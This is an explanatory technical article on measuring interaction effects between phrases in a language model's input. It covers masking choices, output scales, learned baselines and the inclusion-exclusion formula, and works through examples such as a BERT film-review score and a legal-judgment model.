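# Interaction effects between phrases in a language model's input: definition by masking and inclusion-exclusion

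## Why scores for single words are not enough

An interaction effect measures how much a group of phrases in a language model's input changes the model's output beyond the effects of the individual phrases and the smaller groups among them. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can earn together but not separately. Researchers applied it to language models because the most common explanations of a model's output score each word separately, while much of language depends on how words combine.

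### What a model outputs and what attribution does

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

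Many tasks have this form. The Stanford teaching chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* gives an example in which the input is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by the start of an answer, "Charles". The most probable next token is "Darwin". Some models only classify texts, and output a probability for each class, such as the probability that a film review is favorable.

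We can ask why "Darwin" was so probable, or why the review was scored as favorable. An attribution method assigns each part of the input a share of the output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes such methods as determining how much one or several features contributed, where a feature can be any part of the input. For text, the features are usually words or tokens, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) frames the problem this way. Some methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. Others mask a word by replacing it with a neutral placeholder, then record how the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods of both kinds.

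The standard single-word score is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to split a group's joint earnings among its members. Computing it for a sentence means masking every word, restoring the words one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much each word changes the model's score when it is restored. The method is still widely used. *Shapley in Context* (2026), for example, recommends Shapley values for explaining language models in financial risk management.

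### "Her acting never fails to impress"

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) ran this six-word review through BERT, an older and fairly small language model from Google, in a version with extra training on judging sentiment. Positive scores mean a favorable review. The full sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" changed the score to −0.96.

So one word out of six turns the verdict around, and a good explanation ought to make clear why. Here are the Shapley values, which Kang and colleagues printed on their conference poster:

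| Word | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Her | +0.05 |
| acting | +0.01 |
| never | +0.32 |
| fails | +0.19 |
| to | +0.10 |
| impress | +0.31 |

The scores add up to 0.98, as they should. When each word was the only one left unmasked, BERT scored "never" at −0.80 and "fails" at −0.96. But from this list alone, a reader would conclude that "never" is the most positive word in the sentence, just ahead of "impress", and that "fails" is mildly positive.

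The Shapley value for "never" is a correctly calculated average over settings. The word lowers the score in some settings and raises it a lot in others, so the average is positive but doesn't show which settings had which effect.

Recovering that information requires scoring combinations of phrases. Here, a *phrase* is a token, a word, or several words masked or kept as a unit. Let N be the set of all phrases under study, for example N = {never, fails, impress}. A subset S ⊆ N is any selection from N, including N itself and the empty set ∅. The phrases in S stay in the input, and the rest of N is masked. Each phrase is either in S or out of it, so three phrases give 2³ = 8 subsets, and n phrases give 2ⁿ.

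The table below gives the eight scores for those three words, with "Her", "acting" and "to" masked throughout. The poster breaks the review's score down into effects of words and groups of words, and adding these effects gives the scores in the table.

| Phrases kept (S) | BERT's score |
|---|---|
| ∅ (nothing) | 0.00 |
| never | −0.80 |
| fails | −0.96 |
| impress | +0.59 |
| never, fails | −0.89 |
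| never, impress | −0.96 |
| fails, impress | −0.95 |
| never, fails, impress | +0.96 |

"Impress" scores +0.59. Adding "never" lowers the score to −0.96, and adding "fails" instead lowers it to −0.95. If each word changed the score by a fixed amount, "never" would lower it by 1.55 and "fails" by 1.54, so adding both would bring it to −2.50. But adding both makes a double negative, which scores +0.96. No assignment of one fixed number per word can reproduce all four scores.

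The table also shows that the pair "never fails" does not cause the reversal by itself, since it scores −0.89. The two words cancel each other only when the text also says what the acting never fails to do, so the combination that matters most in this sentence has three members.

Eight scores take little compute. The full review has six words and therefore 64 masked versions, which is still manageable, but 20 phrases already give more than a million. Kang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 accepted prompts of around 8,000 words when they were writing, and nobody will ever run a model 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times. This is partly why single-word scores are popular. A person can read a list of n numbers, and there are workable ways to estimate it.

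### Idioms, and answers that need two documents

Words depend on each other in idioms as well as in negation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Neither the color nor the body part has anything to do with inexperience, so there is no sensible way to split the credit between the two words. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with "break a leg", and connects it to an old idea in linguistics, that the meaning of a sentence is composed from the meanings of its words. Adding up word scores is a very simple form of composition, and one would expect it to fail on idioms.

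Phrases thousands of words apart can also depend on each other. Suppose someone asks where the director of a certain film was born, and the prompt includes one article that names the director and another that gives the director's birthplace. Neither article alone gives the answer. HotpotQA, a standard test set built on Wikipedia articles, consists of questions like this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a method for finding interactions in long inputs. Human annotators had marked the sentences that each answer depends on, at most three per question.

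Scoring each article separately does not show whether the model needs both articles or only one. Suppose the answer is worth 1 point and requires both articles. By symmetry, each article gets a Shapley value of ½. If instead each article contains the complete answer, so that either would do, each again gets ½. The scores are identical, even though losing one article makes the model fail in the first case and does no harm in the second.

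Interactions matter more in some tasks than in others. Kang and colleagues found that accounting for them improved explanations much less in multiple-choice reading comprehension, where each phrase was a whole sentence, than in film reviews. They suggest this was probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

Scoring larger units instead of single words solves only part of the problem. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) scores larger, meaningful parts of a programming prompt, on the premise that developers "do not reason one token at a time". This makes the explanation easier to read, and treating "green hand" as one phrase would deal with the idiom. But it requires knowing in advance which words belong together, which is often what one is trying to find out, and those words may not be next to each other.

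### What people want the explanations for

The words were scattered in a puzzle that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The puzzle alters the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In this version, the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever would achieve nothing and might strain a muscle. The model was asked whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is "true", but the model chose "false" 92.1% of the time.

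Shapley values attributed most of the error to the word "trolley", which occurs twice. But *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the model's answers. The interaction method picked out both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate fell to nearly zero. They interpret this to mean that the words in combination trigger the answer to the original, famous puzzle. The test covers only one prompt and one model, but it is a good test because the researchers changed the prompt according to each explanation, and only the change based on the interaction method fixed the error.

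Debugging of this kind is probably the most straightforward use. In a talk on the 2024 work, Kang and colleagues introduced the subject with a glowing review of a scientific paper that a model rates 3 out of 10, and asked which part of the text caused the low rating.

A second use is to check how a model reached a correct answer. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies interactions to models that name the offense in a legal case. In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and then Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly gave "Assault" as the judgment for Andy. Legal experts and volunteers had sorted the phrases of each case into relevant ones, irrelevant ones, and ones that must play no part in the judgment. Everything Bob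 did belongs in the last group, yet the phrase "with a shovel" raised the score for Andy's assault by more than "bit" did. An accuracy measure would count this case as a success, but the same reliance on the wrong person's actions might lead to a wrong judgment in another case.

The same study also looked for bias. In one case two men rob Andy, who is this time the victim. SaulLM's judgment is "Robbery" if the text describes Andy as a judge, but "Not mentioned" if it describes him as a volunteer or a programmer. Swapping the words and comparing the answers is enough to find this difference, without any attribution method. Interactions also show which phrases the occupation acts together with. One of the effects that shrank when the judge became a volunteer was the joint effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", and a list of single-word scores has no entry for such a group.

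Explanations of a model's decisions also matter to people who don't build models. Butler and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know which symptoms led the model to its conclusion. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, emphasize the people affected by a decision, who need some explanation of it before they can contest it. One of their examples is nH Predict, a UnitedHealth tool that drew congressional investigations over improper denials of care. For questions that span several documents, they expect interest mainly from language and safety researchers, who want evidence that a model actually combined the facts.

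Sanchez and Yu also acknowledge that existing tools fall short of this, and their assessment carries some weight because Yu co-wrote *SPEX*. They write that combinations of words "remain difficult to interpret for researchers", let alone for a patient or a defendant. The HotpotQA annotations used to check *SPEX* do not settle the matter, because the annotators marked which text was relevant but not how its parts were supposed to combine. Sanchez and Yu grade *SPEX* "unaddressed" on whether different kinds of reader would take the same meaning from its output.

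## The model's score on a masked prompt

The eight scores for "never", "fails" and "impress" came from running BERT on eight masked versions of one review. The *value function*, v, is the rule that assigns such scores. For each subset S of the phrases, v(S) is the single number that the model yields on the *masked prompt*, which keeps only the phrases in S. Interaction effects are sums and differences of these numbers, so two researchers who define v differently can get different effects from the same model and prompt.

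To define v, a researcher has to choose which pieces of text count as phrases, what replaces a masked phrase, and how to turn the model's output into one number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that score single features and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. In their view, the value function is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. Papers also differ in notation. For example, Kang and colleagues introduce S as the set of *masked* phrases when they describe SPEX, the reverse of the convention here.

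### Which pieces of text to mask

Models process text as tokens, but different models can split the same text differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. Qin and colleagues wanted to compare 50 models on the same questions, so they masked whole words instead of tokens.

Masking part of a meaningful unit can also leave a false statement. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains predictions that a language model makes from table rows written as text. Removing the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", so the researcher sees the model's response to a wrong age instead of a missing one. The method therefore treats a field's name and value as one unit.

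Longer inputs need larger units to keep the number of masked prompts manageable. Kang and colleagues used words as units when they ran SPEX on film reviews, but whole sentences when they ran it on Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA. Units can also be whole documents. When sentences are the units, however, masking can't reveal an interaction between two words in the same sentence.

Another way to keep n small is to pick a few phrases by hand. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* uses ten informative phrases per legal case, such as "chased", "with an axe" and "slightly injured", chosen so that masking all ten would substantially change the judgment. Ten phrases give 1,024 masked prompts. Scoring them with a 14-billion-parameter model took 4 to 15 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics chip.

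All other text is background, which stays in every masked prompt. For multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues masked words in the question and the options but kept the formatting, such as "Answer:" and the letters A to D. In the example where Andy bites Charlie, the names, the date and the question all stay. So v(∅) is usually the score on a prompt that still contains the background text.

Because the background text stays fixed, any effect a phrase has in combination with it counts as the phrase's own effect. For example, the name "Andy" appears in every masked version of the case. If "bit" raises the score for assault only because Andy did the biting, the whole increase still counts as the effect of "bit".

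The results also depend on how many units the prompt is divided into. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that a redundant feature changes the scores of all the others. In the question about a film director's birthplace, the two articles had a Shapley value of ½ each. If we add a second copy of the birthplace article and the model makes no use of the repetition, the value of the article naming the director rises to ⅔, and the two copies get ⅙ each. Merging or splitting phrases also changes interaction effects, and the exact rule for this belongs with their definition.

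### What takes the place of a masked phrase

Suppose we want to mask "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress". The common methods give the model quite different inputs.

| Method | What the model receives | Length and positions |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Her acting fails to impress" | Shorter; later words move forward |
| Mask token | "Her acting ___ fails to impress", with a special token in the gap | Unchanged |
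| Attention masking | The full sentence, but no other position can draw on "never" | Unchanged |
| Baseline embedding | The sentence with a fixed vector in place of the one for "never" | Unchanged |
| Average over replacements | "Her acting often fails to impress", "Her acting rarely fails to impress", and so on | Unchanged if each replacement has as many tokens |

Deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress", which is not a sentence. Deletion also puts words side by side that were apart. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion because it shifts token positions and requires splitting the text into tokens again. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, many implementations insert a replacement for the same reason,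 and results are comparable only between studies that mask in the same way.

A mask token makes the most sense for BERT, which was originally trained to guess words hidden behind that token. For BERT, the token therefore means "some word belongs here". But a heavily masked sentence is unusual even for BERT, because that training hid at most about 15% of a text.

Most current large language models are *decoder-only*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Their training normally includes no mask token, so some other token has to serve as the mask. Qin and colleagues picked one for each of their 50 models, but it is uncertain whether this works well.

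Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared ways of masking tokens on GPT-2, an early decoder-only model from OpenAI. They took explanations that rank tokens by importance, kept the top fifth of the tokens, masked the rest and measured how much of the model's original score remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so chance gives about 50%. On 100 short film-review excerpts, explanations based on the model's attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the masked tokens were deleted. The win rate was 12.9% when they were replaced with the token for unknown words, and 13.4% with the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that mask tokens make decoder-only models produce degenerate output, and they leave these tokens out of their main experiments.

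A win rate of 13% is odd, though, because if the output had merely become noise, the explanation should have done about as well as a random selection. Ties might explain it, because the formula counts a tie as a loss. The chosen tokens may also do worse than random ones when placeholders surround them. Either way, the same explanation of the same model passes with one mask and fails badly with another.

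*Jacobian Scopes (2026)* found that the choice of replacement mattered less. It compares attribution methods on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, first replacing token vectors with zeros and then with the padding token. On LLaMA and Qwen, the new methods kept their ranking relative to the older ones. The researchers tried to avoid the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, because these can attract attention regardless of the content. They did not fully avoid them on Qwen, which uses the same token for padding and the end of a text.

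Attention masking needs no substitute token. In a transformer, the design behind these models, each position gathers information from other positions through attention, and this method blocks access to the masked ones. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compared attention masking with five alternatives on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. For 100 yes/no questions, the researchers masked the entire image and measured the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the one it makes when given only the text. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

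| How the image was masked | Distance from text-only prediction | Average score on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 | +0.03 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.15 |
| Gray image | 3.27 | −0.03 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | +0.14 |

Attention masking came closest, although the comparison favors it because blocking access to the image is almost the same operation as leaving the image out. The last column is more informative here. It gives the paper's Shapley-based score for how much the model relies on the text instead of the image, and the sign of that score depends on the mask. Yet all the methods ranked the 100 questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with attention masking. It seems fairly safe to compare prompts under one mask, but much less safe to interpret the size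 or sign of a single value, which is how interaction effects are usually read.

### Averaging over replacements

Instead of choosing one substitute, a researcher can try many and average the model's scores. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions. Write f for the model's score, x_S for the phrases that stay, and R for randomly drawn text in the masked places. The *marginal* value function is

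v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) ],

where E means the average and R comes from a reference collection without regard to x_S. The *conditional* version averages only over texts X that contain the kept phrases:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal version may fill the masked position with a word that doesn't fit, as in "Her acting Tuesday fails to impress". The conditional version uses only words that fit, such as "never", "often" or "sometimes", but Kumar and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly requires a separate distribution for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. It can also credit a phrase that the model doesn't use, just because that phrase helps predict others that the model does use. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, since the marginal version produces unnatural inputs.

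With text, a good infilling model will also often put "never" back if it is the word that best fits the gap, so masking it will change very little. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, because the conditional score reflects what the rest of the sentence already implies rather than what the model does without the word.

Basu and Chakraborty used a rough form of the marginal approach. They filled gaps with tokens from other examples in the same data set, after filtering out tokens that give away the answer. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72. With infilling, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and scores 0.61. The two words therefore preserve 79% of the original input's gain over the empty input under deletion, but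 39% under infilling.

They then compared deletion and infilling across seven models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four English data sets. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the attention-based explanation won 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under infilling. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it won about 77% of the time under both methods. Most gaps were much smaller. Switching methods moved the win rate across 55%, the minimum Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence, in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and data set. On long film reviews, infilling usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves so little text.

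### From the model's output to one number

In work on interaction effects, the most common way to turn the model's probabilities into one number is to take the log-odds of a fixed target token, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the token's probability. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

Many answers have more than one token. For an answer with tokens y₁, …, yₘ, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* adds up the log-odds:

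v(S) = Σₜ log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ), for t = 1, …, m.

Here pₜ is the probability of yₜ, given the masked prompt and the answer's earlier tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, which are never masked. Because the answer is known in advance, the model can process it together with the masked prompt and compute all m probabilities in one run.

The answer stays the same for every S, so v(S) measures how strongly a masked prompt supports that answer, regardless of what the model would have written by itself. The legal researchers used this in the robbery case, where the victim's occupation changed SaulLM's answer. They scored "Robbery" for both versions because effects on two different answers would not have been comparable.

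Kang and colleagues made other choices for SPEX. For film reviews they used the *logit* of the positive class, the raw number that the model computes before turning its outputs into probabilities. For written answers they used the perplexity of the original answer, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. They took its negative logarithm, which equals the average log-probability per token:

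v(S) = (1/m) Σₜ log pₜ.

Unlike the sum of log-odds, this average does not automatically grow with the length of the answer. *TabSHAP* does not use a fixed answer, and instead scores a masked prompt by how similar the model's class probabilities are to those for the full prompt. Scores near 1 mean a close match.

These choices determine whether two phrases interact. Define the *joint surplus* as the score with both phrases, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. It is zero when each phrase adds the same amount whether or not the other is there. For example, suppose the target's log-odds are −4 with neither phrase, −2 with either one alone and 0 with both. Each phrase adds 2 with or without the other, so the joint surplus in log-odds is zero.

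| Phrases kept | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| First only | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Second only | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| **Joint surplus** | **0** | **+0.28** | **−0.46** |

All three columns describe the same model behavior. In log-odds, each phrase adds 2 and there is no interaction. In probability, a phrase adds 0.10 by itself but 0.38 when the other is present, so the phrases appear to reinforce each other. In log-probability, the scale that perplexity uses, each phrase adds less when the other is present, so they appear to interfere with each other.

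A decent argument for log-odds is that they have no limits, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Phrases that push a probability in the same direction eventually can't move it much further, which produces interactions that have little to do with language. Independent pieces of evidence also add up in log-odds, by Bayes' rule. But log-odds magnify differences that hardly matter in practice. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

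The film review may contain an example of a floor effect. All of BERT's scores there lie between −1 and +1. "Never" scored −0.80, "fails" −0.96 and the two together −0.89, which gives a joint surplus of +0.87. BERT still scored the pair as very negative, even though the surplus looks like two negatives canceling out. If the scale stops at −1, the pair could not have reached the sum of the separate scores, −1.76, and much of the surplus comes from the floor.

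Other interactions persist under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. For example, adding "never" lowers the score when only "impress" is present, but raises it when "fails" and "impress" are both present. Such a rescaling preserves this reversal, so it cannot make "never" contribute a fixed amount. The choice of scale therefore matters little when a phrase's effect changes direction, but it may fully explain an interaction in which only the size of the effect changes.

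### Training a baseline to carry no information

A *baseline value* is what the researcher puts in place of a masked phrase. In the legal study, it is a vector that replaces each masked token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The vector has the same length as the embedding. It could be all zeros or an average over many inputs, but the model may respond to either as if it meant something.

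Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, proposed to learn the baseline from the model instead. A small formula illustrates why the choice matters. Let the model compute

f = w · (p − 2) · (q − 3),

with inputs p = 3 and q = 4, so that f = w. Setting p to 2 makes the product zero whatever q is, so 2 is a natural value for "p is absent", and 3 is the natural value for q. With these baselines the score is w when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. There is one effect, a joint surplus of w.

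If the baseline for both inputs is changed to 1, the scores become 2w with neither input, −2w with only p, −w with only q, and w with both. Alone, p and q now seem to lower the score by 4w and 3w, and the joint surplus grows to 6w, although the function hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues prove that in functions of this product form, m wrong baselines can split one true effect into as many as 2ᵐ effects. They infer that the best baseline is the one that leaves the fewest effects above a small threshold.

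Counting effects for every candidate baseline would take far too long, so the training targets the extra effects that wrong baselines tend to create among small groups of inputs. In the example, p should have no effect until q is present. The procedure keeps a small random subset of the inputs, restores one more input and records how much the score changes. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the baselines, but not the model, so that these changes become smaller. The subsets contained up to a fifth of the inputs for images and up to half for tables.

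For a single prompt, the goal can be met trivially by using each phrase as its own baseline, since masking then changes nothing and all the effects are zero. The paper's formula guards against this by summing the effects over many inputs, because a baseline shared by all of them can't match each one. Training a separate baseline for each prompt weakens this safeguard.

Ren and colleagues tested the learned baselines in several ways:

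- On 100 artificial functions with known correct baselines of 0 or 1, the learned values were on the right side of one half in 98% to 99% of cases. On a set of functions from earlier research, the figure was 87% to 92%.
- On artificial functions made of sums, differences and products, the learned baselines gave correct Shapley values for every input. Zeros were right for 83% of inputs and averages for 73%.
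- On 20 images from each of two standard collections, they measured how much interaction strength remained after masking, relative to the original image. Handwritten digits gave 0.22 with learned baselines, 0.30 with averages and 1.17 with zeros. Small color photographs gave 0.12, 0.80 and 0.66.

The image test is the least convincing because the training minimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The artificial functions are better evidence because the correct answer can be calculated from their formulas. The experiments used artificial functions, tables and images, but no language models. An embedding in a language model has thousands of numbers, and there is no known correct value for an absent word.

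Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to language models. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* uses it and trains the baseline to extract the sparsest interactions, meaning the fewest that matter. This shortens the explanations, but it also means that a low count of interactions is partly a result of the training and not purely a discovery about the model.

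### The objection from unnatural inputs

All of these methods, except perhaps good infilling, produce text that nobody would write. We can infer little from a model's training about how it will respond to such text. If the score drops after masking, the cause may be the missing phrase or just the oddness of the remaining text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information (2026)* raises this problem for tests that remove or keep whole tokens.

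The objection is stronger for interaction effects than for a test that masks one word at a time. With ten phrases, only 56 of the 1,024 masked prompts keep eight or more. The typical masked prompt has lost half its phrases, and the calculation weights it as heavily as a nearly complete one.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and calls masking tests unreliable for large language models, because altered inputs may contain accidental patterns that the model exploits, and because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. The second reason seems weaker as an objection to v. If the model names Darwin no matter which words of the question remain, those words have little effect on the answer, and an effect near zero is correct. It would be wrong, however, to conclude that the model cannot use those words.

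One reply is to make masked inputs familiar to the model. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing explanations. *InstaSHAP* (2025) mentions two related options: training a *surrogate*, a second model that learns to predict the original model's output from masked inputs, and filling the gaps with a generative model. Basu and Chakraborty object that fine-tuning shows how the model would behave if it understood masked inputs. Someone auditing a deployed system wants to know how the system behaves as it is. The same objection applies to a surrogate, because its interaction effects may differ from those of the original model.

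Ren and colleagues instead argue that a baseline shouldn't be judged by how strange it looks to a person, because a model may not respond at all to an odd baseline and may respond to a reasonable-looking one with new patterns. Average pixel values look harmless, but they put gray patches into an image, and the model may pick up the edges of those patches. In their experiments, white noise triggered far fewer strong interactions than normal images did. This is a good point, and it makes the objection measurable, but someone still has to do the measuring for language models. The comparisons by Basu and Chakraborty, *Jacobian Scopes* and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* include no learned baselines, and they evaluate scores for single tokens or image regions, not interaction effects.

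Until such tests exist, Basu and Chakraborty advise using at least two masking methods and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty. A researcher can also check a finding on ordinary text. In the altered trolley problem, the error nearly disappeared when synonyms were substituted, and this can't be a side effect of masking because the rewritten puzzle was normal English. Such a check confirms that a group of words matters, but not the size of the effect, which still depends on the mask and the scale.

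## The interaction effect of a set of phrases

The joint surplus of two phrases is the smallest example of an interaction effect. Call the phrases a and b, and write v(ab) for the score when both stay in the prompt. Keeping only a changes the score by v(a) − v(∅), and keeping only b changes it by v(b) − v(∅). If these two changes added up, the score with both phrases would be

v(∅) + [v(a) − v(∅)] + [v(b) − v(∅)] = v(a) + v(b) − v(∅).

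The interaction effect is the actual score minus this sum:

I(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅).

The last term has a plus sign because every score includes the contribution of the background text. Subtracting v(a) and v(b) from v(ab) removes that contribution twice, but v(ab) includes it only once, so the last term adds it back once.

### Three phrases and more

With three phrases, v(abc) reflects the background, each phrase by itself, each of the three pairs, and whatever the phrases do only as a trio. To isolate the last part, start by subtracting the pair scores v(ab), v(ac) and v(bc). This removes each pair's effect once, as it should, but it removes each single phrase's effect twice, since a belongs to both ab and ac. Adding v(a), v(b) and v(c) repairs that. The background now stands at one copy from v(abc), minus three from the pairs, plus three from the single phrases. One copy is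 left over, and subtracting v(∅) removes it:

I(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅).

This alternating addition and subtraction is the inclusion-exclusion principle. We can also use it to count the people who belong to at least one of three clubs, by adding the three membership counts, subtracting the number who belong to both clubs in each pair, and adding back the number who belong to all three.

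The same pattern works for a set S of any size:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

Here |S| is the number of phrases in S, called the *order* of the effect, and the sum is over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The score v(T) has a plus sign if T lacks an even number of the phrases in S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. When S is empty, the formula gives I(∅) = v(∅), the score of the background text.

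### A worked example

BERT's scores for the film review seem to be bounded between −1 and +1, which makes them awkward for a full calculation. The next table therefore gives invented scores for the same three words on an unbounded scale, such as log-odds, with v(∅) = 0.

| S | Score v(S) | Calculation | Effect I(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −0.6 | −0.6 − 0 | −0.6 |
| fails | −1.0 | −1.0 − 0 | −1.0 |
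| impress | +1.2 | 1.2 − 0 | +1.2 |
| never, fails | +0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0 | +2.0 |
| never, impress | +0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6 − 1.2 + 0 | −0.3 |
| fails, impress | −0.8 | −0.8 + 1.0 − 1.2 + 0 | −1.0 |
| never, fails, impress | +2.1 | 2.1 − (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.8) + (−0.6 − 1.0 + 1.2) − 0 | +1.8 |

The seven effects add up to 2.1, the score with all three words. They also give the score of any masked prompt. If we mask "never", we remove every effect whose set includes it. The remaining effects are −1.0 for "fails", +1.2 for "impress" and −1.0 for the two together, which add up to −0.8, as in the table. Kang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why masking "never" turns BERT's score for the real review negative.

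This is a prediction only in a weak sense, because the −0.8 was itself used in the calculation. To make a real prediction, a researcher would estimate the effects from some masked prompts and use them to predict the scores of other masked prompts.

### Why the effects always add up

*Universal matching* is the theorem that the effects reproduce the score of every masked prompt:

v(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

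*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves it for neural networks in general. The proof replaces each I(T) on the right side with its definition, which gives a sum of scores v(L), where each L is a subset of some T. For a given L, v(L) occurs once for every T that contains L and lies within S. Its sign is plus if T has an even number of phrases more than L, and minus if that number is odd.

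If L is S itself, the only such T is S, so v(S) occurs once with a plus sign. If L is smaller, some phrase x is in S but not in L, and the sets T fall into pairs that differ only in whether they contain x. The two sets in each pair give v(L) opposite signs, so v(L) cancels for every smaller L, leaving only v(S). Ren and colleagues write the same cancellation with binomial coefficients. When S has k more phrases than L, the signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵏ, which is 0 unless k = 0.

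The identity holds exactly for any function on subsets, so it does not depend on language, masking or the model. The scores could come from a trained model, an untrained model or a random number generator. The calculation turns 2ⁿ scores into 2ⁿ effects and can be reversed, so it neither loses nor adds information.

Ren and colleagues call this property faithfulness, and they take it to guarantee that the effects encode the same logic as the network. Li and Zhang, from the same research group, point out in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum match the network's output. The theorem cannot rule that out, so any claim about how a model reasons needs further evidence.

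### Why no other numbers would do

The effects are also the only numbers that satisfy universal matching. Suppose the numbers J(T) satisfy it too, so that for every S, the J values for the subsets of S add up to v(S). The empty set has only itself as a subset, so J(∅) = v(∅). For a single phrase a, v(a) = J(∅) + J(a), which fixes J(a). Working up by size, each larger set adds one equation with one new unknown. The effects I(T) satisfy the same equations, so J(T) = I(T) for every T.

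The same reasoning gives a second definition, equivalent to the first:

I(S) = v(S) − Σ I(T), summed over all T ⊆ S except S itself.

An interaction effect is therefore what a set adds beyond all its smaller subsets. This version is easier to understand, but the alternating sum is easier to apply to a single set because it doesn't require computing the interaction effects of the smaller subsets first.

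The effects I(T) are unique only under the rule used in universal matching, where I(T) counts in full when all the phrases in T are kept, and otherwise not at all. Ren and colleagues call this an AND relationship. In their example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down", and masking any one of the three removes that meaning. If an effect instead counted when *any* of its phrases was kept, a different set of numbers would reproduce the same scores just as exactly. The formula is therefore the right one for AND effects, but its uniqueness does not establish that AND effects best describe a model's behavior.

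### Positive, negative and zero

A positive effect means that the score with all of S kept is higher than the sum of the effects of S's smaller subsets. The score itself may not be positive. Kang and colleagues describe "never" and "fails" as strongly positive in combination, which is easy to misread, because +0.87 is the interaction effect and BERT's score for the pair is not positive.

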